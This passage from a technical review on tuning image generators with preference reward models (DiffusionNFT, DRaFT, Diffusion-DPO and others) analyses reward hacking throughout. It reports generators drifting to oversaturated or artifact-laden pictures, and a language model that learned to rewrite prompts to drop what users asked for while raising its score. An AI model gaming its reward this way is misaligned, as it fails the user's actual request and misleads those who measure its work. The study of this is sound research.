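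DiffusionNFT, which Ban and colleagues used to tune FLUX.2, keeps the group comparison but does without step probabilities. The program takes finished pictures, mixes them with noise as in pre-training, and trains the network on the result. A weight w between 0 and 1 records how well each picture scored against its group, and a constant b controls the size of the changes. The loss is

w ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − w) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

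where v is the true velocity for the noised picture. The prediction v⁺ = (1 − b)v_old + b v_new lies partway from the old network's prediction to the new one's, and v⁻ = (1 + b)v_old − b v_new lies equally far on the other side. Multiplying out the squares shows what this does. For a single training example, the loss is lowest when

v_new − v_old = (2w − 1)(v − v_old) / b

A picture with a weight of one half doesn't change the network. Training moves the network's prediction toward a picture with a higher weight and away from one with a lower weight. Ban and colleagues' conversion turns the striking lighthouse's advantage of 3 into a weight of 0.8, so the prediction moves fairly strongly toward that picture.

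DiffusionNFT's update uses only finished pictures, so any sampler can make them. Liu, He and Li say the method is 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. As Ban and colleagues state the loss, it keeps the new network close only to the one that generated the latest pictures. Small changes can therefore add up over many rounds and move the network far from the reference model.

### Sending the score back through the network

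All these methods treat the reward model as a black box. Most reward models are themselves neural networks, however, so a program can also calculate how the score would respond to a small change in any pixel. Clark and colleagues use this in DRaFT, or direct reward fine-tuning. The objective is the same average reward, written so that the sampler appears in it:

J(θ) = E[ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ]

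Here x_T is the starting noise. Once the noise is fixed, the picture is a smooth function of the network's weights, and the chain rule gives

∇r = (change in score per pixel) × (change in pixels per weight)

Backpropagation through the reward model calculates how the reward changes with the image, and backpropagation through the decoder and denoising steps calculates how the image changes with the generator's weights. Multiplying the two gives a direction for raising the reward from a single image, even if the generator has never made a better one, whereas policy gradient methods estimate that direction from many scores. On the aesthetic predictor, DRaFT, which uses the reward gradient, raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which uses a policy gradient.

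Working backward through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory and gave worse results than working through only a few, because the gradients grow out of control as they pass through more copies of the network. Clark and colleagues raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.303 using all the steps, and to 0.347 using only the last one. A variant that adds noise back to the finished picture and averages the gradients from several such versions reached 0.354. ReFL, an earlier method that Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, stops at a random late step, has the network estimate the clean picture directly, and takes the gradient from that estimate's score.

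Training only the last steps has a drawback, since the layout of a picture forms early. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designed DRTune to reach the early steps cheaply. They write a sampling step as

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ xₜ + bₜ ε_θ(sg(xₜ), t) + cₜ ε

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, ε is fresh noise, and aₜ, bₜ and cₜ are numbers that the sampler sets. The operation sg leaves its input unchanged during generation but blocks the gradient on the way back. The gradient can then reach an early step through simple multiplications by aₜ, without passing through the network at every later step. DRTune trains a few evenly spaced steps in each round.

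The difference was clearest when the reward measured mirror symmetry, a property of the whole layout. DRTune lowered the average asymmetry to 0.06, while the five other versions of reward-gradient training stayed above 0.72. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, DRTune reached an average score of 10.36, although the predictor was trained on human ratings from 1 to 10. The predictor can exceed that scale because it is a linear function of CLIP's representation of the picture, so at least part of the score must be extrapolation. Because Wu and colleagues aimed to optimize a given reward, they did not report general measures of picture quality. Their paper therefore shows how well DRTune optimizes a reward but gives little evidence about whether people would like the pictures.

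### Do reward gradients invite more hacking?

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that reward-gradient methods are more prone to hacking than policy-gradient methods because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients. They based this on a comparison of their policy-gradient method with several others. All the methods tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to raise its ImageReward score, using 1.5 million prompts written by people.

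ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score, 1.29, compared with 0.85 for the policy-gradient model and 0.17 for the starting model. People still preferred the policy-gradient model's images. Sample images from ReFL and DRaFT had fine-grained noise and too much detail.

The idea is plausible because researchers also use the slope of a score with respect to each pixel to build adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a network. Clark and colleagues deliberately used DRaFT to tune a generator so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals largely kept their shapes and took on a catlike texture. Following the slope leads the generator directly to such a weakness, whereas a policy gradient method must first produce a picture that exploits it by chance. A picture with a probability of one in a million will seldom appear in a group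 of 24.

The comparison between DRaFT and the policy-gradient method best supports the hypothesis, because their ImageReward scores on the same prompts were nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.85. DRaFT's pictures had an average aesthetic score of 5.65, below the starting model's 5.78, while the policy-gradient model's pictures scored 5.92. Human raters also ranked DRaFT lower. ReFL's result is harder to interpret because its ImageReward score had risen much further, and any method might have damaged the pictures by that point.

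But the two methods differed in more than their gradients. To prevent over-optimization, Zhang and colleagues trained their model on real captioned images throughout, while DRaFT's published objective has no term for this. They used only images that an aesthetic predictor had scored at least 6, so the extra training may have raised the aesthetic score that they then used for comparison. The human ranking doesn't consistently follow the type of gradient either. RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own best pictures and uses no reward gradients, came last after its training broke down.

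Policy-gradient runs also end in hacking, and some evidence for this predates the hypothesis. Black and colleagues used policy gradients to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make pictures that JPEG compresses poorly. Clark and colleagues tuned the same model toward the same goal with reward gradients and a slightly different measure of compression. Both models eventually produced harsh, fine-grained texture. Black and colleagues' pictures ended as noise with no recognizable content, while Clark and colleagues' lost part of their meaning, as in an octopus with more than eight arms. Black and colleagues also tuned a model on ImageReward without a KL penalty. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score, which they had not used in training, dropped within 25,000 reward queries, though they judged the effect mild.

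Hacking was more serious in later runs on stronger generators. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using an object detector to check the contents of each picture. Without a KL penalty, a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and the average ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With a suitable penalty, quality hardly changed. In He and colleagues' run with a text reader, training with a policy gradient produced the smeared storefront. The rewards in these runs were rule-based, and training never used their gradients, so hacking doesn't require gradient access.

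Both approaches can also reduce variety. Clark and colleagues saw their models collapse to nearly identical high-scoring pictures. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward without a KL penalty, different starting noise also led to nearly the same picture. The separate quality scores rose in that run, so they did not reveal the loss of variety.

DiffusionNFT shows the same pattern, although it uses neither reward gradients nor step probabilities. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2 on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising after quality had leveled off and begun to fall. They also tuned Ideogram 4, another openly available generator, on a preference reward together with a reward for legible lettering, which they added because tuning could badly damage its text. When an AI judge compared the tuned versions with the original, even the best saved version won only 27 percent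 of comparisons after tuning with one preference reward and 33 percent after tuning with PickScore.

Policy gradients are therefore not robust to hacking. Reward gradients probably go further past the point where quality peaks in the same number of steps, because they raise the score much faster, and they can probably expose weaknesses that random samples rarely reveal. Whether they also do more damage for the same increase in score is still open, because none of these experiments ran a fair test, which would give both methods the same penalty and compare their pictures at equal scores.

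### Learning from votes without a reward model

It is also possible to leave out the reward model. Bram Wallace and colleagues did so with Diffusion-DPO, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which starts from the formula for p*. Solving that formula for the score gives

R(x) = β ln( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β ln Z

So every tuned generator has an implied score. A picture scores high if the tuned generator makes it more often than the reference model does. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both pictures because they share a prompt, so it cancels:

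P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [ ln(p(A) / p_ref(A)) − ln(p(B) / p_ref(B)) ]))

Training can now fit the generator directly to recorded votes, in the same way that developers fit a reward model. The exact probability of a picture is still out of reach, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors in its place. The program adds the same kind of noise to the winner and the loser, and both the tuned network and the reference model try to predict it. Let e(x) be the tuned network's squared error on picture x minus the reference model's. The loss is

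−ln( 1 / (1 + exp(k [ e(winner) − e(loser) ])) )

where k is a positive constant that includes β. The loss falls when the tuned network gets better at denoising winners relative to losers.

The generator has no separate reward model to exploit, but the faults in the votes remain. If 65 percent of voters chose the lighthouse without the boat, the best fit sets the difference between the implied scores to 0.62, as it would for a reward model. Suppose the reference model leaves out the boat 10 percent of the time. The fitted generator leaves it out 17 percent of the time at β = 1 and 98 percent at β = 0.1. At the lower β, the 35 percent of voters who wanted the boat almost never get it. This is purely a specification failure, because the generator has fit the votes exactly.

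Tuning also reinforces any other trait that winning pictures tend to share. If most of them came from a generator that favored saturated colors, the update makes saturated colors more likely, whether or not voters cared about saturation.

Over-optimization here means that training keeps widening the gap in implied score between winners and losers in the recorded pairs after people have stopped preferring the generator's new pictures. This differs slightly from the usual meaning because no outside score climbs during training. If each pair has just one vote, the loss has no natural stopping point, because it treats the winner as certain to win and can always shrink a little more if the gap grows.

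The loss can also fall while the generator gets worse at denoising both pictures. If the error rises by 0.01 on the winner and by 0.05 on the loser, the loss falls because the loser's error rose more. The objective doesn't specify what should become more likely in their place.

Training on a fixed set of pairs offers some protection, because no faulty reward model is there to reinforce a strange new kind of picture with a high score. But nothing penalizes such a picture either, because the generator's new pictures aren't used in training. Some newer methods do use them. DGPO, as Liu, He and Li describe it, has the generator make a group of pictures, sorts them into preferred and rejected ones, and applies a loss like that of Diffusion-DPO. This makes training about 20 times faster than existing group methods, but if a reward model does the sorting, its mistakes enter training again through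 the rankings.

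## What does a generator learn from a preference score?

Tuning on a preference score can make pictures better. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev, a predecessor of FLUX.2, on PickScore alone. A vision-language model (VLM) judge then compared pictures from the tuned and untuned models on 1,000 prompts from real users, and chose the tuned model's picture 60.8 percent of the time.

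Hong and colleagues also found gains, but only for the weaker of two generators. They tuned the one-billion and seven-billion parameter versions of Janus-Pro on HPS. GPT-4o then graded the pictures on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. For example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes.

| Janus-Pro version | Agreement with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics | Weighted total |
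|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, tuned on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 7B, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, tuned on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |

Aesthetics improved in both versions. The smaller model also became more realistic and followed its prompts better, while the larger one got worse at both and ended below its starting point overall. If these grades are the true reward, the larger model hacked HPS and the smaller one did not, although both were trained on it.

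### Four rewards on one generator

Hong and colleagues trained the smaller Janus-Pro four times on the same prompts, changing the reward each time to find out what each kind teaches. One run used HPS, and another used Grounding DINO, an object detector. A third used a prompt-match model, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture fits its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with the detector. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and the team tracked eight measures throughout.

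Training on HPS raised the HPS score and the aesthetic predictor's score but lowered the scores from the detector and the prompt-match model. Training on either the detector or the prompt-match model raised that model's own score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of technical image quality. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains. The plots for the HPS run stop at step 1,200 because its measures began to collapse soon afterward.

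None of the rewards consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores both quality and agreement with the prompt. The PickScore result is the most informative because PickScore, like HPS, was trained on people's choices. If the generator had learned what people like in general, PickScore should have risen along with HPS.

For the smaller model, the evidence on faithfulness conflicts, so Hong and colleagues' description of this mismatch between measures as a direct manifestation of reward hacking is too strong. Under HPS training, the detector and prompt-match scores fell, but GPT-4o's grade for agreement with the prompt rose from 0.242 to 0.296. On another benchmark, a text-matching score barely changed, from 0.506 to 0.507. These measures use different prompts and check different things, so they could all be right, and a drop in one automatic score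 is weak evidence that the pictures got worse.

Under HPS, the generator made pictures with vivid backgrounds and striking colors, often so saturated that the scene looked unreal. The detector and the prompt-match model led to plain scenes centered on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Adding the detector to HPS did not remove the saturation.

### Why the colors drift

Saturated color under HPS also occurs outside Janus-Pro, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a run with HPSv2 as the reward in which the score kept rising while the pictures became severely over-saturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the score also rose, but the pictures drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

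Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, found a similar contrast in inpainting, the task of filling in a missing region of a picture. For each gap, they generated 16 fillings and scored them with a reward model. They paired the highest-scoring filling, as the winner, with the lowest-scoring one, as the loser, and trained the generator on these pairs with the Diffusion-DPO loss. Pairs chosen by HPSv2 led to bright, vivid, detailed pictures, while pairs chosen by PickScore led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones.

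One preference score gives higher values to bright pictures and another to dim ones. Both were trained on people's votes, so people's tastes alone cannot easily explain the difference. The scores come from different voters, instructions, pictures and training runs, and these experiments do not show which of these is the cause. Whatever the cause, the generator learns a bias of the particular reward model along with anything the voters wanted.

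Vivid color is probably such a common result because a picture for any prompt, whether of a bear or a teacup, can be made more vivid. If the reward model scores vivid pictures even slightly higher, nearly every batch pushes the generator in the same direction. Being faithful to the prompt requires something different for each prompt, so those updates do not accumulate as simply. Little in the reward model's training would have taught it to stop favoring saturation at some point, unless its voters saw extremely saturated pictures and rejected them.

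Whether a push toward vivid color does any harm depends on the generator. Shen and colleagues tuned two inpainting models, BrushNet, whose pictures are already vibrant, and FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures are plainer. GPT-4 graded the results on a benchmark:

| Pairs chosen by | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| chance | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |

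PickScore's bias toward muted pictures suited the vibrant model, while the plain model benefited from HPSv2's bias toward vivid ones. The same pattern held on a second benchmark. Compared with the noise estimated from randomly chosen pairs, the gains on FLUX.1 Fill look small, but BrushNet's gain with PickScore is clearly larger. With HPSv2, BrushNet's pictures became too bright and intricate. As the training data grew, results with HPSv2 worsened under GPT-4 evaluation, even though several reward models gave higher scores.

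A bias in a reward model can correct a weakness in one generator and make another worse. It can also help and then harm the same generator, first raising its color intensity to a pleasing level and then raising it too far.

### Artifacts under every reward

With all four of Hong and colleagues' rewards, the generators drew artifacts such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and overlapping outlines, and in one case merged a human body with a bear's head. Most scores do little to prevent this. On the team's 202 artifact pairs, HPS picked the clean picture 53 percent of the time, and the aesthetic predictor only 42 percent.

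HPS was close enough to chance that artifacts may not affect its score. The aesthetic predictor, however, scored the picture with the artifact higher in 118 of the 202 pairs. Random guessing would land that far from an even split only about 2 percent of the time. Tuning on this predictor might therefore make artifacts more common. The flawed pictures may have scored higher because they also had richer colors or more detail.

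A network can learn something about artifacts from preference votes. ImageReward reached 68 percent on the same pairs, counting ties as half, the best result among the existing scores. Only ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues built for this purpose, did better, at 80 percent. Yet ImageReward was one of the worst rewards for tuning in Ban and colleagues' experiments.

### Why did faithfulness fall 14 percent in one run and 1 percent in another?

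In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps. On held-out prompts, the model's average HPSv3 score rose 33 percent, while faithfulness, measured as the share of checklist questions the pictures passed, fell about 14 percent. When they tuned FLUX.1-dev on PickScore for 1,250 steps, faithfulness fell only 1.1 percent.

The 33 percent rise is hard to interpret because only differences between HPSv3 scores are meaningful. The faithfulness percentages do not have this problem, since a checklist score of zero means the picture passed none of the checks.

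The two runs differ in both the generator and the reward model. Ban and colleagues also ran the other two combinations, which helps separate the effects of the generator from those of the reward model. The table shows each tuned model's win rate against its untuned version, as judged by the VLM, and its faithfulness on the 310 difficult prompts of the Arena-T2I Hard benchmark.

| Generator | Reward | Wins against untuned model (%) | Faithfulness before tuning | Faithfulness after tuning | Change |
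|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 52.2 | 0.328 | 0.353 | +8% |
| SD 3.5 Medium | HPSv3 | 32.9 | 0.328 | 0.281 | −14% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 60.8 | 0.446 | 0.463 | +4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 50.7 | 0.446 | 0.468 | +5% |

HPSv3 greatly reduced faithfulness on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but slightly improved it on FLUX.1-dev, so the large loss came from the combination of score and generator. The small loss for FLUX.1-dev with PickScore became a small gain on the difficult prompts, so it is safer to read that result as little or no change.

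The Stable Diffusion runs had a KL penalty to limit drift (β = 0.01) and the FLUX.1-dev runs had none, yet Stable Diffusion suffered the larger loss, so the penalty does not explain the difference. FLUX.1-dev, the stronger generator, may have been able to make more pictures that were both attractive and faithful, so that training could raise its score without giving up content. But the runs also differed in length and number of sampling steps, and none of the comparisons match the tuned models at equal gains in score.

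Human voters rated the HPSv3 model more favorably than the VLM judge did. Ban and colleagues tuned a Stable Diffusion model on PickScore and a checklist together, then had people compare it with several others. It won 55.9 percent of votes against the untuned model, 56.2 percent against the PickScore model, 63.0 percent against the HPSv3 model and 95.5 percent against the ImageReward model. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds across these pairings, the HPSv3 model would win about 43 percent of direct votes against the untuned model, the PickScore model about 50 percent and the ImageReward model about 6 percent. These estimates are rough, since the HPSv3 figure is based on only 189 votes, but they put the HPSv3 model well ahead of the ImageReward model. The VLM judge had rated those two almost equally, at about 33 percent each against the untuned model.

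### Does a more accurate reward model do less damage?

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that reward models with low accuracy on human choices are easier to hack, because training can raise their scores through superficial features. If they are right, the reward model that best predicts people's choices may also be the safest to optimize. CLIP, one of their weak models, matched 60.3 percent of choices in their test. After 400 steps of tuning on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3 percent, while HPS fell by 2.8 percent and another preference score fell by 4.4 percent.

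Ma and colleagues report a result that fits this idea. They used DanceGRPO, another method that compares pictures within a group, to tune generators separately with ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3. HPSv3, which had predicted people's choices best, led to less hacking than the other three. This evidence comes from the developers of HPSv3 and is based on sample pictures.

A model that scores well on fixed pairs may not make a good reward. In the *Arena-T2I Hard* runs, PickScore did better than HPSv3 as a reward on both generators, although HPSv3 predicts votes more accurately on Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and HPDv3. Similarly, ImageReward recognized artifacts better than HPS, but people overwhelmingly rejected the Stable Diffusion model tuned on ImageReward.

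Among the better reward models, accuracy at predicting preference votes does not reliably show which one is safe to optimize. One likely reason is that tuning produces pictures unlike those in the test sets. Accuracy is still useful, since a generator can learn little from a reward model that cannot predict votes at all.

### Dropping the request without changing the generator

A preference score can lead to unfaithful pictures even when the generator stays fixed. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, Lim and Gandelsman (2026) froze Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev and trained a language model to choose the settings for each picture. In separate runs, the language model set the generator's prompt, a negative prompt listing things to avoid, the guidance scale (how strongly the prompt steers each step), or the noise schedule. Each of these could change from one step to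 the next.

Lim and Gandelsman saw severe reward hacking when they used HPSv3 as the reward, although they had expected the frozen generator to limit it because its pictures could not drift far from their usual range. The table shows how often pictures made with the learned settings beat pictures made with the default ones, according to HPSv3 and to Gemini, a VLM used to judge both beauty and agreement with the request.

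| What the language model controlled | SD 3.5: HPSv3 (%) | SD 3.5: Gemini (%) | FLUX.1-dev: HPSv3 (%) | FLUX.1-dev: Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 65.4 | 37.7 | 67.5 | 12.5 |
| Negative prompt | 73.8 | 57.3 | 42.5 | 65.8 |
| Guidance scale | 63.3 | 42.3 | 65.0 | 47.4 |
| Noise schedule | 47.9 | 52.7 | 65.8 | 57.9 |

Lim and Gandelsman conclude that most settings traded Gemini wins for HPSv3 wins, but this happened in four of the eight runs, and two others improved on both measures. By far the largest loss came when the language model rewrote the prompt for FLUX.1-dev. The new pictures beat the default ones about two times in three on HPSv3 but lost seven times in eight with Gemini.

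Rewriting the prompt gives the system a direct way to leave out what the user asked for, whereas in the other settings the generator still receives the original words. Lim and Gandelsman observed that the language model learned to ignore small but important details and favor beauty. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a hallway in black and white, but HPSv3 scored a color picture higher (10.95) than a black-and-white one (9.28).

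The ability to rewrite prompts did not cause the problem by itself. When Gemini's comparisons served as the reward instead, the rewritten prompts for FLUX.1-dev won 60.3 percent of comparisons judged by Gemini and 57.5 percent of those judged by HPSv3. The Gemini result is partly circular because Gemini also provided the reward, but HPSv3 was not used in that training.

This experiment also shows that unfaithful pictures can look normal. The frozen generators could already make attractive pictures that ignored part of a request, and they needed only a different prompt to do so. A check for visual defects would miss these pictures.

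### Five million votes and two strong generators

The reward models discussed so far are all public, and PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on pictures from generators of 2023 or earlier. A newer reward model trained on far more data might do better. In their later work on FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4, Ban and colleagues trained one on about five million Arena votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. They first removed careless voters. They also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures by up to 5 percent and added a little noise, to make the score depend less on such properties.

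They then tuned FLUX.2 on this Arena reward alone, and separately on PickScore alone, and in both runs quality soon fell while the reward kept rising. The team saved five versions during each run and reported the one that did best against the untuned model on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. The runs on Ideogram 4 followed the same plan, with the added reward for lettering. Two VLM judges compared the pictures:

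| Generator | Preference reward | Wins against untuned model, Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | Wins against untuned model, GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | Arena reward | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| FLUX.2 | PickScore | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena reward | 26.6 | 28.5 |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 33.4 | 40.3 |

On FLUX.2, the judges disagree about which reward is better. The choice of prompts adds an uncertainty of about ±2.5 percentage points, which is too small to explain the disagreement, so the judges must favor different things. Neither found a clear improvement with either reward. On Ideogram 4, both judges found that tuning made the pictures worse and that the Arena reward did more damage. Each result comes from a single training run, and picking the best of five saved versions on the same prompts slightly inflates the figures.

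Outdated votes cannot be the main explanation for these failures, because the Arena reward was trained on recent generators and still did worse than the older PickScore on Ideogram 4. Tuning may help less when the generator is already strong. Ideogram 4, which had an Arena rating of 1,204 before tuning, lost much more than FLUX.2, which started at 1,133. The two versions of Janus-Pro fit this pattern, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium does not, since it gained less from PickScore than the stronger FLUX.1-dev.

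For FLUX.2, Gemini also judged faithfulness and general visual quality separately. On faithfulness, it favored the untuned model over those tuned with either reward, and increasingly so as training went on. With the Arena reward, the pictures looked as good as the untuned model's or better, so the overall result of 50.7 percent doesn't show that they left out more of what people had asked for.

Ban and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the single score. It adds up everything that voters cared about, so a gain in something easy to improve, such as beauty, can make up for a missing object. In their sample pictures, the tuned model added generic decoration and ignored requested content. Their explanation also fits the model's slightly better result on another set of 791 prompts, where preference-only tuning won 52.7 percent of comparisons, because those prompts were generally simpler and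 gave the model less content to omit.

### What 205 failures had in common

Adding checks based on the prompt removed much of this damage. A FLUX.2 model trained on the Arena reward and two checklists, one for requested content and one for unwanted additions, won 64.2 percent of comparisons with the untuned model. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures by this model and found two recurring patterns.

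One pattern was garbled or unrequested text. In one example, the prompt asked for no lettering, but the tuned model put meaningless strings of characters on a napkin. The other was a drift toward photorealism when the prompt named a different style, as in the Elsa Beskow example. The team did not report how many of the 205 cases showed each pattern.

The design of the reward helps explain why the prompt checks did not prevent stray text. The first checklist covered only what the prompt mentioned, so it did not penalize scribbles on a napkin. The second checklist could catch them, but it applied only to prompts that left little room for additions, about 3,100 of the 10,000 used in training. For the other prompts, only the preference score could discourage stray text.

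The first checklist did cover style, but usually in only one question, and the average training prompt had 18 questions. If the Arena reward was clearly higher for images with a photographic look, that gain could outweigh the small loss from failing the style question.

The evidence that tuning caused the drift to photorealism is fairly good, because the untuned model kept the requested style in the team's example. It is less clear that tuning caused the garbled text. The official instructions for expanding FLUX.2 prompts warn that the model produces gibberish on objects such as signs and screens unless the prompt supplies the exact words. The weakness therefore existed before tuning, though tuning may have made it more visible by adding more objects that normally carry text to the images.

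Oversaturated color was not among the recurring faults. Varying the colors by up to 5 percent while training the Arena reward may have helped, although such small changes would offer little protection against a strong preference for vivid pictures. The faults may also depend on the generator. When Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram 4 on the same combination of rewards, plus the one for lettering, they saw no clear sign of either fault.

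## What happens when a user asks for something the reward model dislikes?

Most prompts allow a picture that is both faithful and attractive, but sometimes a user wants a blurry snapshot, a gloomy street or a plain face. A faithful picture then has qualities that voters usually mark down. A reward model that takes the prompt into account should still score it above a more attractive but less faithful picture.

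### Prompts for blur, gloom and clashing color

Guo, Qian and colleagues, who also criticized HPSv3's vote filter, ran the broadest test of this in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025), later a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They took 300 ordinary captions and picked two to four qualities for each, such as lighting, clarity, color or emotion. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, then rewrote each caption to request the bad version of those qualities, as defined in an annotation guide. One rewritten prompt describes a blurry, noisy, flat picture of a pizza. Ten generators each drew one picture from each ordinary caption and one from its rewritten version.

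Guo and colleagues tested the reward models by giving them the rewritten prompt and both pictures. They used Qwen3-VL to judge which picture fit that prompt better, counted its choice as the correct answer, and left out ties. The table gives each model's accuracy and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a model favors the rewritten-prompt picture more strongly in a pair where that picture is correct than in a pair where it is not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

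| Model | Preference training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP | no | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | yes | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS, first version | yes | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | yes | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | yes | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | yes | 0.381 | 0.385 |

The accuracies are less informative than they look, because the rewritten-prompt picture was nearly always the correct answer. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections, and for most models the accuracy and F1 score together imply that this picture was correct in about nine pairs out of ten or more. A rule that always chose it would have been more accurate than PickScore. BLIP's accuracy and F1 score cannot both be right for such a sample, so its exact figures are doubtful. The AUROC depends less on this imbalance, although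 it is imprecise because few pairs had the opposite answer. It still puts both untuned networks ahead of every preference reward.

The labels are another weakness, since the model that judged the pictures also wrote the prompts. Eighteen people checked 40 of its judgments and agreed with 92 percent of them once ties were removed, but the check left out pictures that might upset someone. GPT-5, which Guo and colleagues used as a second judge, matched the labels 85.3 percent of the time, and PickScore matched them 85.1 percent, so some of PickScore's apparent errors may be close calls.

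Neither problem can explain HPSv3's result. Random guessing would be right half the time however unbalanced the answers were, and HPSv3 was right much less often. When the rewritten-prompt picture was correct, HPSv3 scored the conventional picture higher about 60 percent of the time.

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training causes the failure, because CLIP and BLIP matched images to the prompts well enough without it. The argument is good for PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, which were all built from those two networks. It is weaker for HPSv3, because the comparison includes no untuned version of its starting network, Qwen2-VL. Still, a newer vision-language model can probably match images to a request for blur at least as well as CLIP can.

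A more likely cause is the human votes used to train the reward models. People seldom ask an image generator for an ugly picture, so beauty counted in a picture's favor in nearly all the training pairs. The network had few examples from which to learn that a prompt sometimes reverses this. HPSv3's annotators were also told to judge more than how well the picture matched the text. Guo and colleagues grant that the reward models may have succeeded at finding pleasing pictures, but they object to the task itself. This is a specification failure, and it exists before anyone tunes a generator on the score.

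### Which generators complied?

Guo and colleagues then compared the generators. For each prompt, Qwen3-VL judged whether a generator's picture from the rewritten prompt fit that prompt better than its ordinary picture did. Any improvement, however small, counted as a success. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, still failed on about 64 percent of the prompts.

The next table shows how much the HPSv3 score changed for some of the generators. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the ordinary caption, so the score here is a rough measure of conventional polish. A large drop means that the generator made a much less polished picture when prompted to.

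| Generator | Tuning | Ordinary picture | Picture from rewritten prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | base version | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Flux Krea | one team's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | base version | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | object detector | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
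| Nano Banana | not public | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux's attempts at bad pictures scored higher than FLUX.1-dev's ordinary ones. FLUX.1-dev's scores moved almost three times as far when the prompt asked for a bad picture, so DanceFlux did not simply inherit its failure. If faithfulness to the prompt is the true reward, DanceFlux hacked its score on these prompts. Its reward included a CLIP score that was meant to keep pictures faithful to the prompt. CLIP recognized the requested pictures well in the first test, but its score evidently had too little weight in the reward.

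The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore is a less clear case. Its success rate was not significantly lower than the untuned model's, but its polish dropped only about half as much. Because the slightest move in the requested direction counted as a success, a generator could succeed while following the request only partway. The success rate does not capture this difference, though a user who wanted a picture full of murk and noise would probably notice it.

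Tuning for looks did not always reduce the drop. Playground 2.5, an aesthetically tuned relative of the generator SDXL, dropped 4.2 points, while SDXL dropped 4.0. Guo and colleagues attribute SDXL's smaller drop to its low starting quality, which left less room for decline. Flux Krea moved farther than FLUX.1-dev even though its developers had tuned it to their own taste, which included a dislike of the glossy look common in generated pictures. It also started from a rawer version of the Flux model, so the developers' taste may not explain the difference.

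The strongest counterexample is Nano Banana, a closed model from Google. Its ordinary images were about as polished as FLUX.1-dev's, but it reduced that polish far more than FLUX.1-dev did when prompted to. A generator can therefore produce attractive images by default and still follow unusual prompts. How Google achieved this is unknown, so we can't tell from this result what avoiding the trade-off requires.

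### Frightened faces, protest art and photographs

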